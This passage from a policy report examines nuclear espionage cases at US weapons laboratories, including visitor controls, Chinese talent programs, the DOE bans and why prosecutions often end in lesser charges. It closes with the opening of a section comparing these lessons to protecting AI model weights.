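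Some classified information therefore reached foreign visitors. GAO did not describe the information or say whether it concerned weapons design. The auditors also did not establish whether the visitors recognized what they had heard or passed it on to their governments.

Staff often regarded the rules as a nuisance. Los Alamos let foreigners into controlled areas unescorted at night to preserve what one official called a "campus atmosphere." When a laboratory restricted the hours of some visitors from sensitive countries, their host moved them and his research elsewhere. In a security test, an employee watched people without badges carry off a complete computer and discuss what to take next, but did not challenge them.

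The three laboratories had few people to enforce the rules. Their counterintelligence programs had the equivalent of 9.4 full-time staff in fiscal 1996, and Los Alamos had little more than one. DOE accepted all of GAO's recommendations, though it thought the auditors overrated background checks. In congressional testimony the next year, GAO still warned that foreigners had been in buildings after hours without an escort.

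### The exchange with China

American and Chinese weapons scientists began visiting each other after China opened to foreign contact under Deng Xiaoping. The only specific purpose of these meetings in the 1980s was for the United States to learn more about the Chinese program. They ended after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

The exchange of the 1990s was more formal. The United States wanted China to sign a ban on nuclear tests and better control its nuclear materials. It also feared that Chinese organizations were supplying Pakistan's nuclear program. In February 1994 six senior officials from China's nuclear complex visited the three American weapons laboratories. In January 1995 the laboratories' directors proposed joint work to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which runs China's weapons program.

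The result was the U.S.-China Arms Control Technical Exchange. Its participants discussed how to guard and account for nuclear material, control exports and verify a test ban. Congress separately barred DOE from spending money on cooperation with China that concerned nuclear weapons themselves. At its peak, the exchange occupied only the equivalent of two full-time scientists a year at each American laboratory. Each country paid its own costs.

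The exchange's main product was a working demonstration of modern methods for protecting and tracking nuclear material, which opened near Beijing in July 1998. American and Chinese scientists also wrote a bilingual primer on the subject. Better protection would benefit the United States too, by making Chinese plutonium and uranium harder to steal.

The Cox Committee treated both the earlier contacts and the formal exchange as a way American secrets could reach China. It also complained that nobody had definitively weighed their risks against their benefits. Marco Di Capua, a physicist responsible for Chinese affairs at Livermore, answered the committee in a chapter of the Stanford critique by Johnston and colleagues.

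Di Capua argued that officials had recognized the danger of espionage from the start and set controls on the exchange. A group from several departments, including State, Defense and Energy, approved its subjects. Chinese visitors to the laboratories could not enter classified areas, except for the director's office when protocol required it. Americans going to China received a counterintelligence briefing before they left and answered questions when they returned. They traveled as a group, brought their own interpreters, booked their own hotels and spoke English even if they knew Chinese.

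The travel rules were sensible, because Chinese weapons scientists had approached both Peter Lee and Wen Ho Lee in hotel rooms. Hosts have fewer chances to make such approaches when a delegation stays together.

Di Capua went too far in claiming that the exchange never came close to any science that could help China's weapons. He had worked on it himself and could not have heard every conversation. His defense covers only the program that began in 1994, and he described no comparable controls for the 1980s. Those controls also did not reflect how the laboratories treated other visitors. He wrote that Livermore checked the backgrounds of Chinese participants and that Los Alamos and Sandia had similar programs, but GAO found that those two laboratories obtained background checks on almost none of their Chinese visitors.

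Still, the committee offered no evidence that the exchange had leaked anything. China stopped taking part in early 1999, after the accusations became public. A Chinese institute postponed its work on verifying the test ban, and a senior Chinese diplomat canceled his visit to an arms control meeting at Sandia, saying the visit would inflame passions.

### Visitors and employees

The Congressional Research Service noted that the publicly named suspects in the early Chinese cases were scientists employed by the laboratories. Soviet intelligence did benefit from official wartime exchanges, which brought Fuchs and Nunn May to American laboratories. But the British had cleared both men for secret work, so they resembled trusted insiders more than today's visitors to unclassified areas.

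Panofsky argued that, because there were no known losses, restricting visitors was like closing the barn door when no horse had been stolen. He had twice visited the Chinese weapons academy and found his hosts more forthcoming than Americans were with Chinese guests. Rudman's panel criticized DOE but also judged the visitor program valuable. A group of senior scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out in a paper that foreigners made up half the graduate students in crucial technical fields, and warned that severe restrictions would cut the laboratory off from the universities it depended on.

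Critics reply that elicitation leaves no record, so the lack of known losses does not prove much. The audits support them, because hosts had failed to write most of the reports that might have revealed a suspicious question. Some DOE officials told GAO in 1988 that the lax checks had kept the department from finding problems and given it a false sense of security.

Other evidence of losses may be secret. GAO's auditors received classified briefings on recent cases of possible theft or compromise in which foreigners at DOE laboratories had "played a prominent role." They could not publish the details, and the FBI and the CIA refused some of their requests for information. A 1983 DOE study had concluded that visits and assignments might have given potential adversaries a significant amount of important technology.

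Panofsky was right that the Cox Committee had not shown a loss, but the wording of the 1997 audit gives good reason to suspect there had been one. The public evidence supports checking visitors and questioning their hosts afterwards. It only weakly supports excluding visitors altogether, because the proven disclosures to foreigners at the laboratories were mistakes by American employees.

### From waivers to bans

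In June 1999 the House of Representatives voted 266 to 159 against a two-year moratorium on visitors from sensitive countries. Four months later, the law that created the National Nuclear Security Administration imposed a more flexible one. The law required background checks and suspended visits from sensitive countries until the heads of the FBI, the CIA and DOE's counterintelligence office had certified that security was adequate. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson could make exceptions case by case, and in December he said he would begin to do so.

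Congress later tightened access through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. A Senate bill called the GATE Act would extend similar restrictions to DOE's other national laboratories.

DOE figures cited in a June 2026 letter from senators show about 1,900 visits and 1,300 assignments from China across all its laboratories in the previous year, and about 2,100 employees from China. A new proposal for a ban followed in August. The figures indicate how many staff and research partners DOE could lose under a complete ban, but not how many of these people came near weapons work, because most of DOE's laboratories do not design weapons.

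A ban on Chinese citizens would also not prevent the kind of leak that investigators have documented. Peter Lee was an American citizen with a clearance, and he gave away information in Beijing.

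## What did China's talent programs gain from the laboratories?

China has also openly hired scientists from the weapons laboratories through talent programs, which offer posts, pay or grants to researchers working abroad. Dozens of people who once worked at Los Alamos have joined such programs, and some of them went on to do military research in China. They took valuable skills with them, but nobody has publicly shown that a talent program obtained a weapons secret from a laboratory.

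### What the contracts offer and require

The Chinese Academy of Sciences started the first large talent program in 1994. The best known, Thousand Talents, began in 2008 under the Communist Party department that controls appointments, and a branch for scientists under 40 opened in 2011. China runs more than 470 talent programs, according to *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a study by Strider Technologies, an American company that sells security intelligence.

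Scientists applied for posts at Chinese institutions, sometimes because a professor there suggested it. The Thousand Talents program paid successful applicants 1 million yuan (about $155,000), plus 3 to 5 million yuan for research. Its youth branch offered 500,000 yuan, a research subsidy of 1 to 3 million yuan, and an appointment in China.

Many recruits move to China, but some programs let them keep their American jobs. Under a 2001 Chinese government document, scholars overseas could be paid to take part-time technical posts in China, start companies there based on their patents, or use their foreign institutions to train Chinese employers' staff. Strider writes that contracts typically require recruits who stay abroad to take in visiting scholars and postdoctoral researchers from China, and that the host institution often doesn't know of this obligation. The Department of Energy warned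 in its order *Foreign Government Sponsored or Affiliated Activities* (2020) that some programs also tell participants to hide their involvement from American institutions.

Scientists may lawfully change jobs, move to China, publish there and use the skills they have learned. But a second job can conflict with the first, for instance if its contract promises a Chinese university the patent on an invention that belongs to the American employer. A federal employee can commit a crime just by accepting the pay. *Ex-LANL Physicist Takes Plea Deal in Chinese Recruitment Case* (Leone, 2020) reports that in 2018 a judge sentenced Chunzai Wang, a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, to time served for illegally supplementing his government salary through Chinese programs. Most staff of the weapons laboratories work for contractors, so different rules apply to them.

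It is a crime to knowingly lie to federal investigators about such a contract, export controlled technology without a license, or steal an employer's trade secrets. Prosecutions connected with Thousand Talents have involved very different conduct. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had concealed his part in the program, of related false statements and tax offenses. Five months later a chemical engineer who had applied to the program received a 14-year prison sentence for conspiring to steal trade secrets for a company in China.

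### Turab Lookman

Turab Lookman, a theoretical physicist, is the only weapons laboratory employee in this report's opening table whose offense was concealing foreign ties. He was born in India, moved to Britain at 13 and taught in Canada for about 20 years before joining Los Alamos in 1999. APA Justice, an Asian American advocacy group, records that he became a US citizen in 2008 and wrote more than 250 scientific papers. In 2017 the laboratory named him a fellow, one of its highest honors. He held a Q clearance.

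Lookman came into contact with China partly through the laboratory's own joint research with Chinese scientists, including a project on new materials. Xue Dezhen, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, persuaded him to apply to Thousand Talents for a fellowship at a Chinese research center. The Washington Times (2020) reported that China was to pay him $75,000. According to the indictment, as described in *Lawyers Post Ex-LANL Physicist's Application to Chinese Talent Program* (Leone, 2020), he had accepted a position before November 14, 2017.

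Prosecutors accused Lookman of hiding this in a questionnaire, a debriefing with a laboratory counterintelligence officer, and an interview with a federal background investigator, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Charged With Making False Official Statements* (2019). He filled in the questionnaire in 2017 and spoke to the counterintelligence officer on June 6, 2018. The Associated Press' *US scientist pleads guilty to lying about China contact* reports that he had come under scrutiny after telling a co-worker he was a citizen of four countries. A grand jury indicted him on May 22, 2019, the FBI arrested him, and Los Alamos fired him.

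In January 2020 Lookman pleaded guilty to lying to the counterintelligence officer, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other two counts. The officer had asked whether Thousand Talents had recruited him or he had applied for a job with it. Lookman admitted answering "no" although he had been recruited, had applied and had been accepted into the program for pay, according to the Department of Justice's *Former scientist from Los Alamos National Laboratory pleads guilty in federal court* (2020).

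The offense carried up to five years in prison. ExchangeMonitor's *Ex-LANL Physicist Gets 5 Years Probation, $75K Fine, for Lying* (2020) reports that prosecutors asked for six months, partly as an example to others, while the defense argued that prison would be dangerous for a man of nearly 70 during the COVID-19 pandemic. On September 11 Judge William Johnson gave him five years of probation and a $75,000 fine, the same amount China had offered him. He had to stay in New Mexico while on probation.

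Prosecutors never charged Lookman with passing secrets, but they told the court that he had "betrayed his country" by working with the Chinese Communist Party. His guilty plea does not support so broad a claim, since it covered only a false answer to one official. His lawyers said that his collaboration with China involved nothing classified and that the government had exaggerated his access to secrets. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but prosecutors did not allege otherwise in the charges.

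The lawyers also argued that in 2017 and 2018 many scientists saw Thousand Talents as ordinary scientific cooperation. That may explain why Lookman applied, but it does little to excuse his answer to a direct question. His lie mattered even if he gave China no secrets, because a foreign government that secretly pays a scientist can threaten to expose him if he refuses further requests. Security officers therefore rely on cleared employees to report foreign offers.

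Investigators who concentrated on scientists of Chinese descent, as some did in the earlier cases, could easily have missed him.

### Counting the "Los Alamos Club"

In 2017 the South China Morning Post reported that so many former Los Alamos scientists were working in China that people called them the "Los Alamos Club." The newspaper did not name the members, and Greg Levesque of Strider told Federal News Network that this omission prompted his company's study. Strider's researchers used open sources, tracing careers through Chinese university pages, official announcements, patents and the laboratory's own publications.

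They identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021:

| Post at Los Alamos | Returned to China | Selected for Thousand Talents or its youth branch |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 15 | 13 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 98 | 46 |
| Visiting scholars | 49 | None recorded |
| Total | 162 | 59 |

At least 90 of the 113 staff and postdoctoral researchers joined a Chinese talent program of some kind. The study says "at least one" of the 15 staff members had a Q clearance. There may have been more, since clearances rarely appear in public records, but Fox News' *China recruited top scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory to aid military* (2022) went beyond this evidence in claiming that many of the 15 had very high clearances.

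Strider Technologies' advertising also makes stronger claims than its study does. A company marketing page, *Los Alamos to the PRC*, refers to a "hidden network" and "covert recruitment." The study relied on public information, and its foreword states that it does not suggest anyone named in it broke the law.

The study lists five military fields in which former Los Alamos scientists have helped China: hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound), warheads that penetrate deep into the earth, unmanned vehicles, jet engines, and quieter submarines. None of these is nuclear warhead design, but Strider also found at least seven alumni with ties to the academy that runs China's nuclear weapons program, and at least 13 who worked for defense organizations or took part in research those organizations sponsored.

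The study's central figure is Chen Shiyi, a turbulence expert who worked at Los Alamos in the 1990s. He later directed a laboratory at Peking University that, according to Strider, played a key role in developing China's hypersonic glide vehicle. From 2015 to 2020 he was president of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, which employed at least 15 Los Alamos alumni by 2022. His career shows how one recruit can attract others, but it is weaker evidence of what China gained from Los Alamos, because he had also held senior posts at Johns Hopkins University and scientists around the world publish on turbulence.

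The most specific example of a possible technology transfer involves earth-penetrating warheads. Zhao Yusheng, a permanent staff member with a Q clearance, led a project on very hard materials for such warheads in 2004 and 2005. A postdoctoral researcher he had sponsored returned to China and in 2007 filed a defense patent on a similar technology. Strider concludes that the researcher "likely leveraged or replicated" work from Los Alamos.

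That conclusion is plausible, since the researcher had worked with Zhao and probably took home much of what he had learned. But Zhao had described the promise of these materials in a Los Alamos journal in 2004, so the similarity between the two projects does not show that the researcher took anything secret or even unpublished.

Strider also counted only the scientists who returned to China, 162 over 35 years, or fewer than five a year on average. Without a count of those who stayed in the United States after working at Los Alamos, readers cannot tell whether the returnees were a large share. The United States may have gained more from those who stayed than it lost through those who left, and the returnees had also worked for Los Alamos.

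In October 2022 several members of Congress wrote to DOE and the White House science office about Strider's study, asserting that China and other adversaries had "infiltrated" American laboratories (Office of Rep. Waltz, 2022). The letter responded to Strider's findings but did not independently check them.

### DOE's ban

Lookman was indicted for lying about Thousand Talents roughly two weeks before the Department of Energy (DOE) formally banned participation on June 7, 2019. The energy secretary had already set out a policy on talent programs in a January memorandum. The original order, *DOE O 486.1* (2019), covered certain programs sponsored by countries the department considered a risk. Berkeley Lab, a DOE laboratory, listed these countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

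DOE replaced the order on September 4, 2020, with much wider rules. No one may receive an exemption to join a listed country's talent program. Employees also need approval from the energy secretary or a delegated official for most other ties to these countries, including jobs, grants, free laboratory space and unpaid honorary titles. Contractors must report known cases every quarter, and anyone with a forbidden tie has at most 30 days to give up either the tie or the DOE work while the department decides.

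The definition of a talent program also changed. The Department of Energy's *DOE Definition of a Foreign Government Talent Recruitment Program* (2019) described a talent program as an attempt to acquire American research by recruiting people. The 2020 definition covers any effort a foreign government organizes, manages or funds to recruit scientists or students, whether or not the aim is to acquire American research.

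The wider rules exempt outside researchers who use DOE's instruments under a standard agreement, as well as projects under official international agreements. A scientist may also accept in-kind help, such as the use of equipment, if its sole purpose is to write an openly published paper with foreign colleagues. Other DOE policies did restrict collaboration. In 2019 the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the department was planning a "risk matrix" that would bar work with particular countries in particular technical fields.

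A ban is easier to enforce than a rule that makes officials judge each contract, and it makes clear that joining is unacceptable. But DOE still depends largely on employees to report themselves. Someone who has already signed a contract may now have more reason to hide it, because disclosure means giving up either the contract or the job, and the 30-day limit helps only people willing to make that choice.

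### Do prosecutions drive scientists away?

The Justice Department listed Lookman's case under its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and other threats from China that began in November 2018. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, though prosecutors could still bring the same charges. Matthew Olsen, who headed its national security division, said he had found no bias in the department's decisions, but that the initiative's name had fed a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

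Critics objected most strongly to cases against scientists who had failed to disclose a tie to China but had stolen nothing. Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, spent several months at a Chinese university while considering a job there and did not tell Kansas. He never took the job or any money from the Chinese university. His trial judge found no evidence that he had shared proprietary information with anyone in China, according to Chemistry World. In 2024 an appeals court overturned his remaining conviction, for making a false statement.

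A scientist with Chinese colleagues could reasonably conclude from Tao's case that a mistake on a form might end a career. It is harder to establish how many people left for that reason. Strider's figures show that recruitment from Los Alamos into Thousand Talents peaked between 2013 and 2016, at about ten people in some years, before the China Initiative began. Money and good posts must have attracted most of these recruits. The figures cannot show whether prosecutions later led others to leave, because information about the program began disappearing from Chinese public sources in October 2018.

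Fear could benefit China even if it drove away only a small share of scientists. If, as a hypothetical, one in ten of the roughly 2,100 employees from China at DOE's laboratories went back out of fear, China would gain 210 trained scientists, more than Strider traced from Los Alamos over 35 years. People who leave take their tacit knowledge with them, whether a program recruited them or suspicion drove them out.

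Investigators can punish lies and thefts, but they cannot stop people from using what they have learned. About 60 percent of the returnees Strider found had been postdoctoral researchers. Because those posts are temporary, many of them would have had to look for another job even if China had not offered them one.

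## Why do so many cases end in lesser charges?

Prosecutors never accused Turab Lookman of passing secrets, so his conviction for a false statement roughly matched what he had done. The outcomes for Peter Lee and Theodore Hall are harder to explain. Lee admitted briefing Chinese weapons scientists on classified work but did not go to prison. Hall described the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, and the government never charged him. These outcomes are partly due to what American law requires prosecutors to prove, and partly due to the information they would have to reveal in order to prove it.

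### What prosecutors must prove

No single American law covers every disclosure of secrets. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) describes several statutes that apply depending on who received the information, the defendant's state of mind and the kind of information involved.

| Offense | Recipient | State of mind | Information | Maximum |
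|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 794 | A foreign government, its agent or its citizen | Intent or reason to believe it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | National defense | Life, or death in some cases |
| Espionage Act, section 793, willful disclosure or retention | Anyone not entitled to it, or nobody if the defendant kept it | Willfulness | National defense | 10 years |
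| Atomic Energy Act, disclosure with intent | Anyone | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Restricted Data | Life |
| Atomic Energy Act, disclosure with reason to believe | Anyone | Reason to believe it will have that effect | Restricted Data | 10 years |
| Section 1924, removal of documents | Nobody | Knowing removal, with intent to keep them in an unauthorized place | Classified | 5 years (1 year before 2018) |
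| Section 1001, false statements | Federal officials | Knowingly lying about something that matters | None needed | 5 years |

Section 794, the U.S. Code's *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, is the law against spying in the ordinary sense. It covers attempts as well as completed deliveries. Since 1994 a court can impose the death penalty only if the offense led to the death of an American agent or directly concerned nuclear weapons or certain other major defense secrets.

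Section 793 does not require a foreign recipient. But a defendant who passed on information without handing over a document is harder to convict, because prosecutors must also show that he had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, part of the Atomic Energy Act, a person who meant to help a foreign nation can get life in prison, while one who only had reason to expect that result can get ten years. A prosecutor who doubts he can prove intent can charge the lesser offense.

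Delivery to a foreign power is usually the hardest element to prove, because it tends to happen in private, often abroad, between people who both want to hide it. Intent is the next hardest, because a jury has to infer it from what the defendant did. Proving that the information mattered to national defense is easier in principle. The Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly in 1941, and Mulligan and Elsea note that courts tend to defer to the government's judgment. In practice, though, the government may not want to explain the secret to a jury.

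Prosecutors can also run out of time. According to the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship*, they have ten years to bring charges under sections 793 and 794, except for capital offenses. Investigators took five to eleven years to identify most of the wartime atomic spies.

### Graymail and the 1980 Act

Graymail is the pressure on prosecutors to drop charges when a trial would expose secrets. A defendant can create this pressure by demanding classified evidence that has little to do with his case, but he may also need classified evidence to defend himself. A subcommittee of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the more sensitive the stolen information was, the harder the law was to enforce.

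Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) explains how it works:

1. The defendant gives written notice of the classified information he expects to reveal, in enough detail that the government knows what is coming. If he does not, the judge can exclude it.
2. The government can ask for a hearing on whether the evidence is admissible. The judge must hold it in private if the Attorney General certifies that an open hearing could reveal secrets, and must rule on each item in writing.
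3. If the judge admits an item, the government can offer a summary instead, or concede the fact that the item would prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself.
4. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still refuse to disclose the information. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal it and normally has to dismiss the indictment. A judge who thinks dismissal would be unjust can drop only some of the counts or decide a disputed point against the government.

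Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, the government can appeal an unfavorable ruling on classified evidence before the trial starts. Prosecutors can therefore find out in advance which secrets a trial would expose, but they may still have to choose between exposing them and losing the case. Wen Ho Lee pleaded guilty while the two sides were still fighting over such evidence.

The Act also does not help in cases that never reach court. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) notes that the government may often protect its secrets by not prosecuting.

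### Fuchs, Hall and the Rosenbergs

Klaus Fuchs pleaded guilty in London on March 1, 1950, at a hearing that lasted less than two hours. He received 14 years, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that was not an enemy. Because he had confessed, prosecutors did not need to use decrypted Soviet messages as evidence.

FBI agents questioned Theodore Hall and his friend and courier, Saville Sax, in Chicago in March 1951. Both denied spying. The FBI had a decrypted telegram that named Hall but could not show it to a jury, and Lona Cohen, his other courier, had disappeared. Prosecutors had no confession or witness, so they could not bring a case.

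The 1980 Act would probably not have saved the case. It could have protected secrets that Hall's lawyers wanted to use, but the main evidence against him was a secret telegram, and jurors would have had to see it or something very close to it.

The government had a much stronger case against Julius Rosenberg because his accomplices were willing to testify. At his trial in New York in March 1951, David and Ruth Greenglass described how he had recruited them, and Harry Gold described collecting David's notes in Albuquerque. Prosecutors charged Julius and Ethel Rosenberg and Morton Sobell with conspiracy to commit espionage, so they had to prove an agreement to spy and some act to carry it out, but not that any particular secret had reached Moscow.

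The need for secrecy did not stop the Rosenberg trial. When prosecutors produced a copy of Greenglass's sketch of the bomb, the Rosenbergs' lawyer, Emanuel Bloch, asked the judge to seal it, perhaps to make his clients look patriotic. A modern defense lawyer would be more likely to insist on questioning experts about the sketch, hoping the government would back down.

The Rosenbergs faced the death penalty because the conspiracy had begun in wartime. The peacetime maximum was then 20 years. Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced them to death in April 1951, and they died in the electric chair on June 19, 1953. Sobell and Gold received 30 years each, and Greenglass 15. Prosecutors never charged Ruth Greenglass.

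The evidence against Ethel was much weaker than the evidence against her husband. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, suggested in 1950 that charging her might serve as a "lever" to make Julius talk. The most damaging testimony was that she had typed the notes of her brother, David Greenglass, who admitted half a century later that he did not remember her doing so. The sentences also did not reflect how much each person had given away. Fuchs had told the Soviets far more than Julius Rosenberg had, but he was tried in another country and had confessed.

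### Peter Lee's plea

Peter Lee, unlike Hall, confessed on videotape. In December 1997 he pleaded guilty to attempting to communicate defense information in 1985 and to lying on a travel form in 1997. Together the two offenses carried up to 15 years in prison. In March 1998 Judge Terry Hatter fined him $20,000 and sent him to a halfway house for a year. Hatter also put him on probation for three years and ordered him to do 3,000 hours of community service.

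The prosecutor in Los Angeles had wanted to use section 794, but his supervisor and Justice Department headquarters overruled him, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A headquarters lawyer objected that DOE had declassified the 1985 information before anyone discovered the crime, and said the Justice Department had never brought a section 794 case in that situation. He also feared Lee would claim to have hoped to discourage China from exploding nuclear devices. Government documents gave that goal as one reason for declassifying the research.

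The Navy was the main obstacle to charging Lee over his 1997 lectures on radar. One of its officials wrote that public attention to the subject could do more damage than the lectures had. He had not seen the confession, and nobody had briefed him on how the 1980 Act could protect the Navy's secrets. The headquarters lawyer had already decided that it was "not even a close call," based on a public web page and open testimony. Livermore scientists then explained in classified memos how Lee had gone beyond the published material, but the department did not change its position.

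The ten-year limit on the lesser charge had expired for the 1985 disclosures, so Lee had to waive it before he could plead guilty. Prosecutors still had leverage because they could charge him under section 794, which carried a possible death sentence, but the officials involved disagreed about whether they would. The prosecutor believed he had to accept the plea or get almost nothing. His superior at headquarters later said he would have reconsidered section 794 if the talks had failed. Meanwhile, a colonel had told the Defense Secretary that prosecutors would bring the heavier charge if Lee refused the plea.

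In return for Lee's full cooperation, the government agreed to ask for only a "short period of incarceration." When Lee kept giving evasive answers, the prosecutor kept to the agreement because he thought he had no alternative. Justice Department officials had expected to keep questioning Lee in prison, where he would have had a reason to talk. They lost that leverage when Judge Hatter sent him to a halfway house.

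Senator Specter thought Lee should have faced section 794 charges for both disclosures. He was right that declassification in the 1990s did not make a 1985 disclosure lawful. But a conviction was less certain than he suggested, because government experts disagreed about the radar work and prosecutors had orders to protect some of their best evidence.

His criticism of the timing is more convincing. The government made the plea bargain two months before DOE had assessed the harm, though it faced no deadline. In 2000 Congress required prosecutors to brief agencies whose secrets were at stake, so that the agencies would understand their options before opposing a trial.

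### Katrina Leung and James Smith

The case against Katrina Leung, an FBI informant suspected of also working for China, collapsed because of a bargain with another defendant. The FBI had paid her $1.7 million over 18 years, CBS News reported. In the early 1990s, two incidents ten months apart indicated that she was giving China classified information, but FBI supervisors failed to act and relied on James Smith, her handler and lover, to deal with their concerns. The FBI received credible information in May 2000 that she was spying but did not begin investigating for another year, according to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight* (2006).

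Prosecutors charged Leung in May 2003 with copying and keeping defense documents. They did not charge her with delivering them. That would have been difficult to prove because the FBI had paid her to gather information about China, and she could have said that her contacts with Chinese officials were part of the job.

Smith was charged with gross negligence in handling defense documents and with concealing the affair. In May 2004 he pleaded guilty to the concealment under an agreement that let him keep his pension but barred him from sharing information with Leung and her lawyers. A judge ruled that this restriction obstructed her access to a witness and dismissed the charges against her in January 2005. She pleaded guilty that December to making false statements and to a tax offense. According to the Congressional Research Service, she received three years of probation and a $10,000 fine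 and agreed to answer the FBI's questions for 18 months.

### Mishandling and stings

Jessica Quintana's case only ever involved mishandling classified material. She worked for a contractor at Los Alamos, scanning classified documents into a computer system. In October 2006, police investigating drugs at her home found classified papers and computer storage devices. She said she had taken the material home to catch up on work, and investigators found no evidence that she had given it to anyone. She pleaded guilty in 2007 to a misdemeanor and received probation. Prosecutors did not reduce an espionage case to reach that result, because her offense was minor by law.

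A sting makes delivery much easier to prove. The Atomic Energy Act, like section 794, punishes attempts, so an FBI agent can pose as the foreign buyer and record everything. Prosecutors then do not need an intercepted telegram or a source in a foreign government.

In 2008 and 2009 Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had left Los Alamos two decades earlier, gave information on nuclear weapons to an undercover agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Prosecutors did not accuse Venezuela of any involvement. The indictment included charges that carried up to life in prison. In his 2013 plea, Mascheroni admitted passing the information with reason to believe it would help Venezuela, an offense that carries up to ten years under the Atomic Energy Act. He received five years. His wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, who had also worked at the laboratory, received a year and a day.

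Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer in the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, wrote to a foreign government in 2020 offering to sell it documents containing Restricted Data on submarine reactors. That government gave his package to the FBI. An undercover agent paid him in cryptocurrency, and he left memory cards at agreed places, one of them inside a peanut butter sandwich. His wife, Diana, acted as a lookout.

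The Toebbes pleaded guilty in early 2022 under agreements that would have given Diana about three years in prison and her husband, Jonathan, between 12 and 17. Judge Gina Groh rejected the agreements as too lenient. After the couple pleaded guilty again, Groh sentenced Jonathan to more than 19 years and Diana, who had tried from jail to get him to lie for her, to more than 21.

### How often do cases end this way?

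The table covers the main cases that led to a prosecution, along with two suspects whom prosecutors decided not to charge.

| Person | Suspicion | Charge | Conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | Spying for the Soviet Union | Passing secrets | As charged | 10 years |
| Klaus Fuchs | Spying for the Soviet Union | Passing secrets | As charged | 14 years |
| Julius and Ethel Rosenberg | Spying for the Soviet Union | Espionage conspiracy | As charged | Death |
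| Morton Sobell | Spying for the Soviet Union | Espionage conspiracy | As charged | 30 years |
| Harry Gold | Spying for the Soviet Union | Espionage conspiracy | As charged | 30 years |
| David Greenglass | Spying for the Soviet Union | Espionage conspiracy | As charged | 15 years |
| Theodore Hall | Spying for the Soviet Union | None | None | None |
| Gwo-Bao Min | Spying for China | None | None | None |
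| Peter Lee | Spying for China | Attempted disclosure, false statement | As charged | 1 year in a halfway house |
| Wen Ho Lee | Spying for China | 59 counts of mishandling, 39 with a possible life sentence | One count of retention | 278 days, already served |
| Katrina Leung | Spying for China | Copying and keeping documents | False statements, tax offense | Probation |
| James Smith | Negligence, concealment | Gross negligence, concealment | Concealment | Probation |
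| Jessica Quintana | Mishandling | Mishandling | As charged | Probation |
| Pedro Mascheroni | Selling secrets to a supposed Venezuelan | Atomic Energy Act and other offenses | Lesser Atomic Energy Act and other offenses | 5 years |
| Marjorie Mascheroni | Helping her husband | Atomic Energy Act and other offenses | Conspiracy, false statements | 1 year and 1 day |
| Turab Lookman | Concealed foreign ties | Three false statements | One false statement | 5 years' probation |
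| Jonathan Toebbe | Selling secrets to a foreign state | Atomic Energy Act | Conspiracy | Over 19 years |
| Diana Toebbe | Helping her husband | Atomic Energy Act | Conspiracy | Over 21 years |

Sixteen of these 19 people were suspected of passing secrets or helping someone else do so. Courts sentenced 11 of them to prison or death for it. Peter Lee admitted passing secrets and received a light sentence for a lesser offense. Wen Ho Lee and Leung were convicted for other conduct, and Hall and Min never faced charges.

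Lesser charges are therefore typical of the Chinese cases, in which no court has convicted anyone under section 794 or the Atomic Energy Act, but not of nuclear spying cases overall. Spies more often escaped prosecution altogether. Of the eight Soviet atomic sources whose detection this report traced earlier, only Nunn May, Fuchs and Greenglass faced a court over their atomic spying.

### Weak evidence, excessive charges and bargains

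Some cases ended in light sentences or without charges because the government could not prove guilt. Hall is the clearest example, since KGB files later confirmed what he had done. Min may be another, but prosecutors also decline to charge innocent people. Outsiders cannot tell the two situations apart, so a light sentence or a dropped case is not evidence that someone was a spy.

Prosecutors seem to have charged Wen Ho Lee too severely at first, so the original indictment needs more explanation than the plea.

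Prosecutors have also accepted lesser charges to learn what a suspect gave away. An intelligence agency may value that knowledge more than a long sentence, because it can use it to change its plans or look for other spies. Wen Ho Lee, Peter Lee and Leung all agreed to answer questions as part of their pleas. The exchange is worthwhile only if the suspect is truthful, and Peter Lee evidently did not tell the whole truth.

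The threat of harsh punishment does not reliably produce answers either. The government let the Rosenbergs know they might save their lives by confessing. Julius refused, and the government never learned from him who else had been in his network.

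## Which lessons apply to AI secrets?

Writers on AI policy often compare the companies that build the most capable AI models to wartime Los Alamos, and some draw lessons from its spies. Several of those lessons still apply, though all need adjusting. An AI developer's most valuable secret has no good nuclear counterpart, because a thief who copies it gets the finished product, not just a description of it.

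### What an AI developer has to protect

The model behind a chatbot consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Training a leading model takes months and an enormous amount of computing power, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result.

Soviet intelligence never obtained anything like stolen AI model weights. The nearest equivalent would be a complete bomb, plutonium included, that a spy could duplicate. The implosion design it did obtain was of no use to Kurchatov until his reactors had made plutonium.

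The thief still needs computing power to run the model, but much less than the developer used to train it. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold one copy, and a few more could hold the working data. A government could get that many chips even if it could not buy them openly. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies at once, would take far more.

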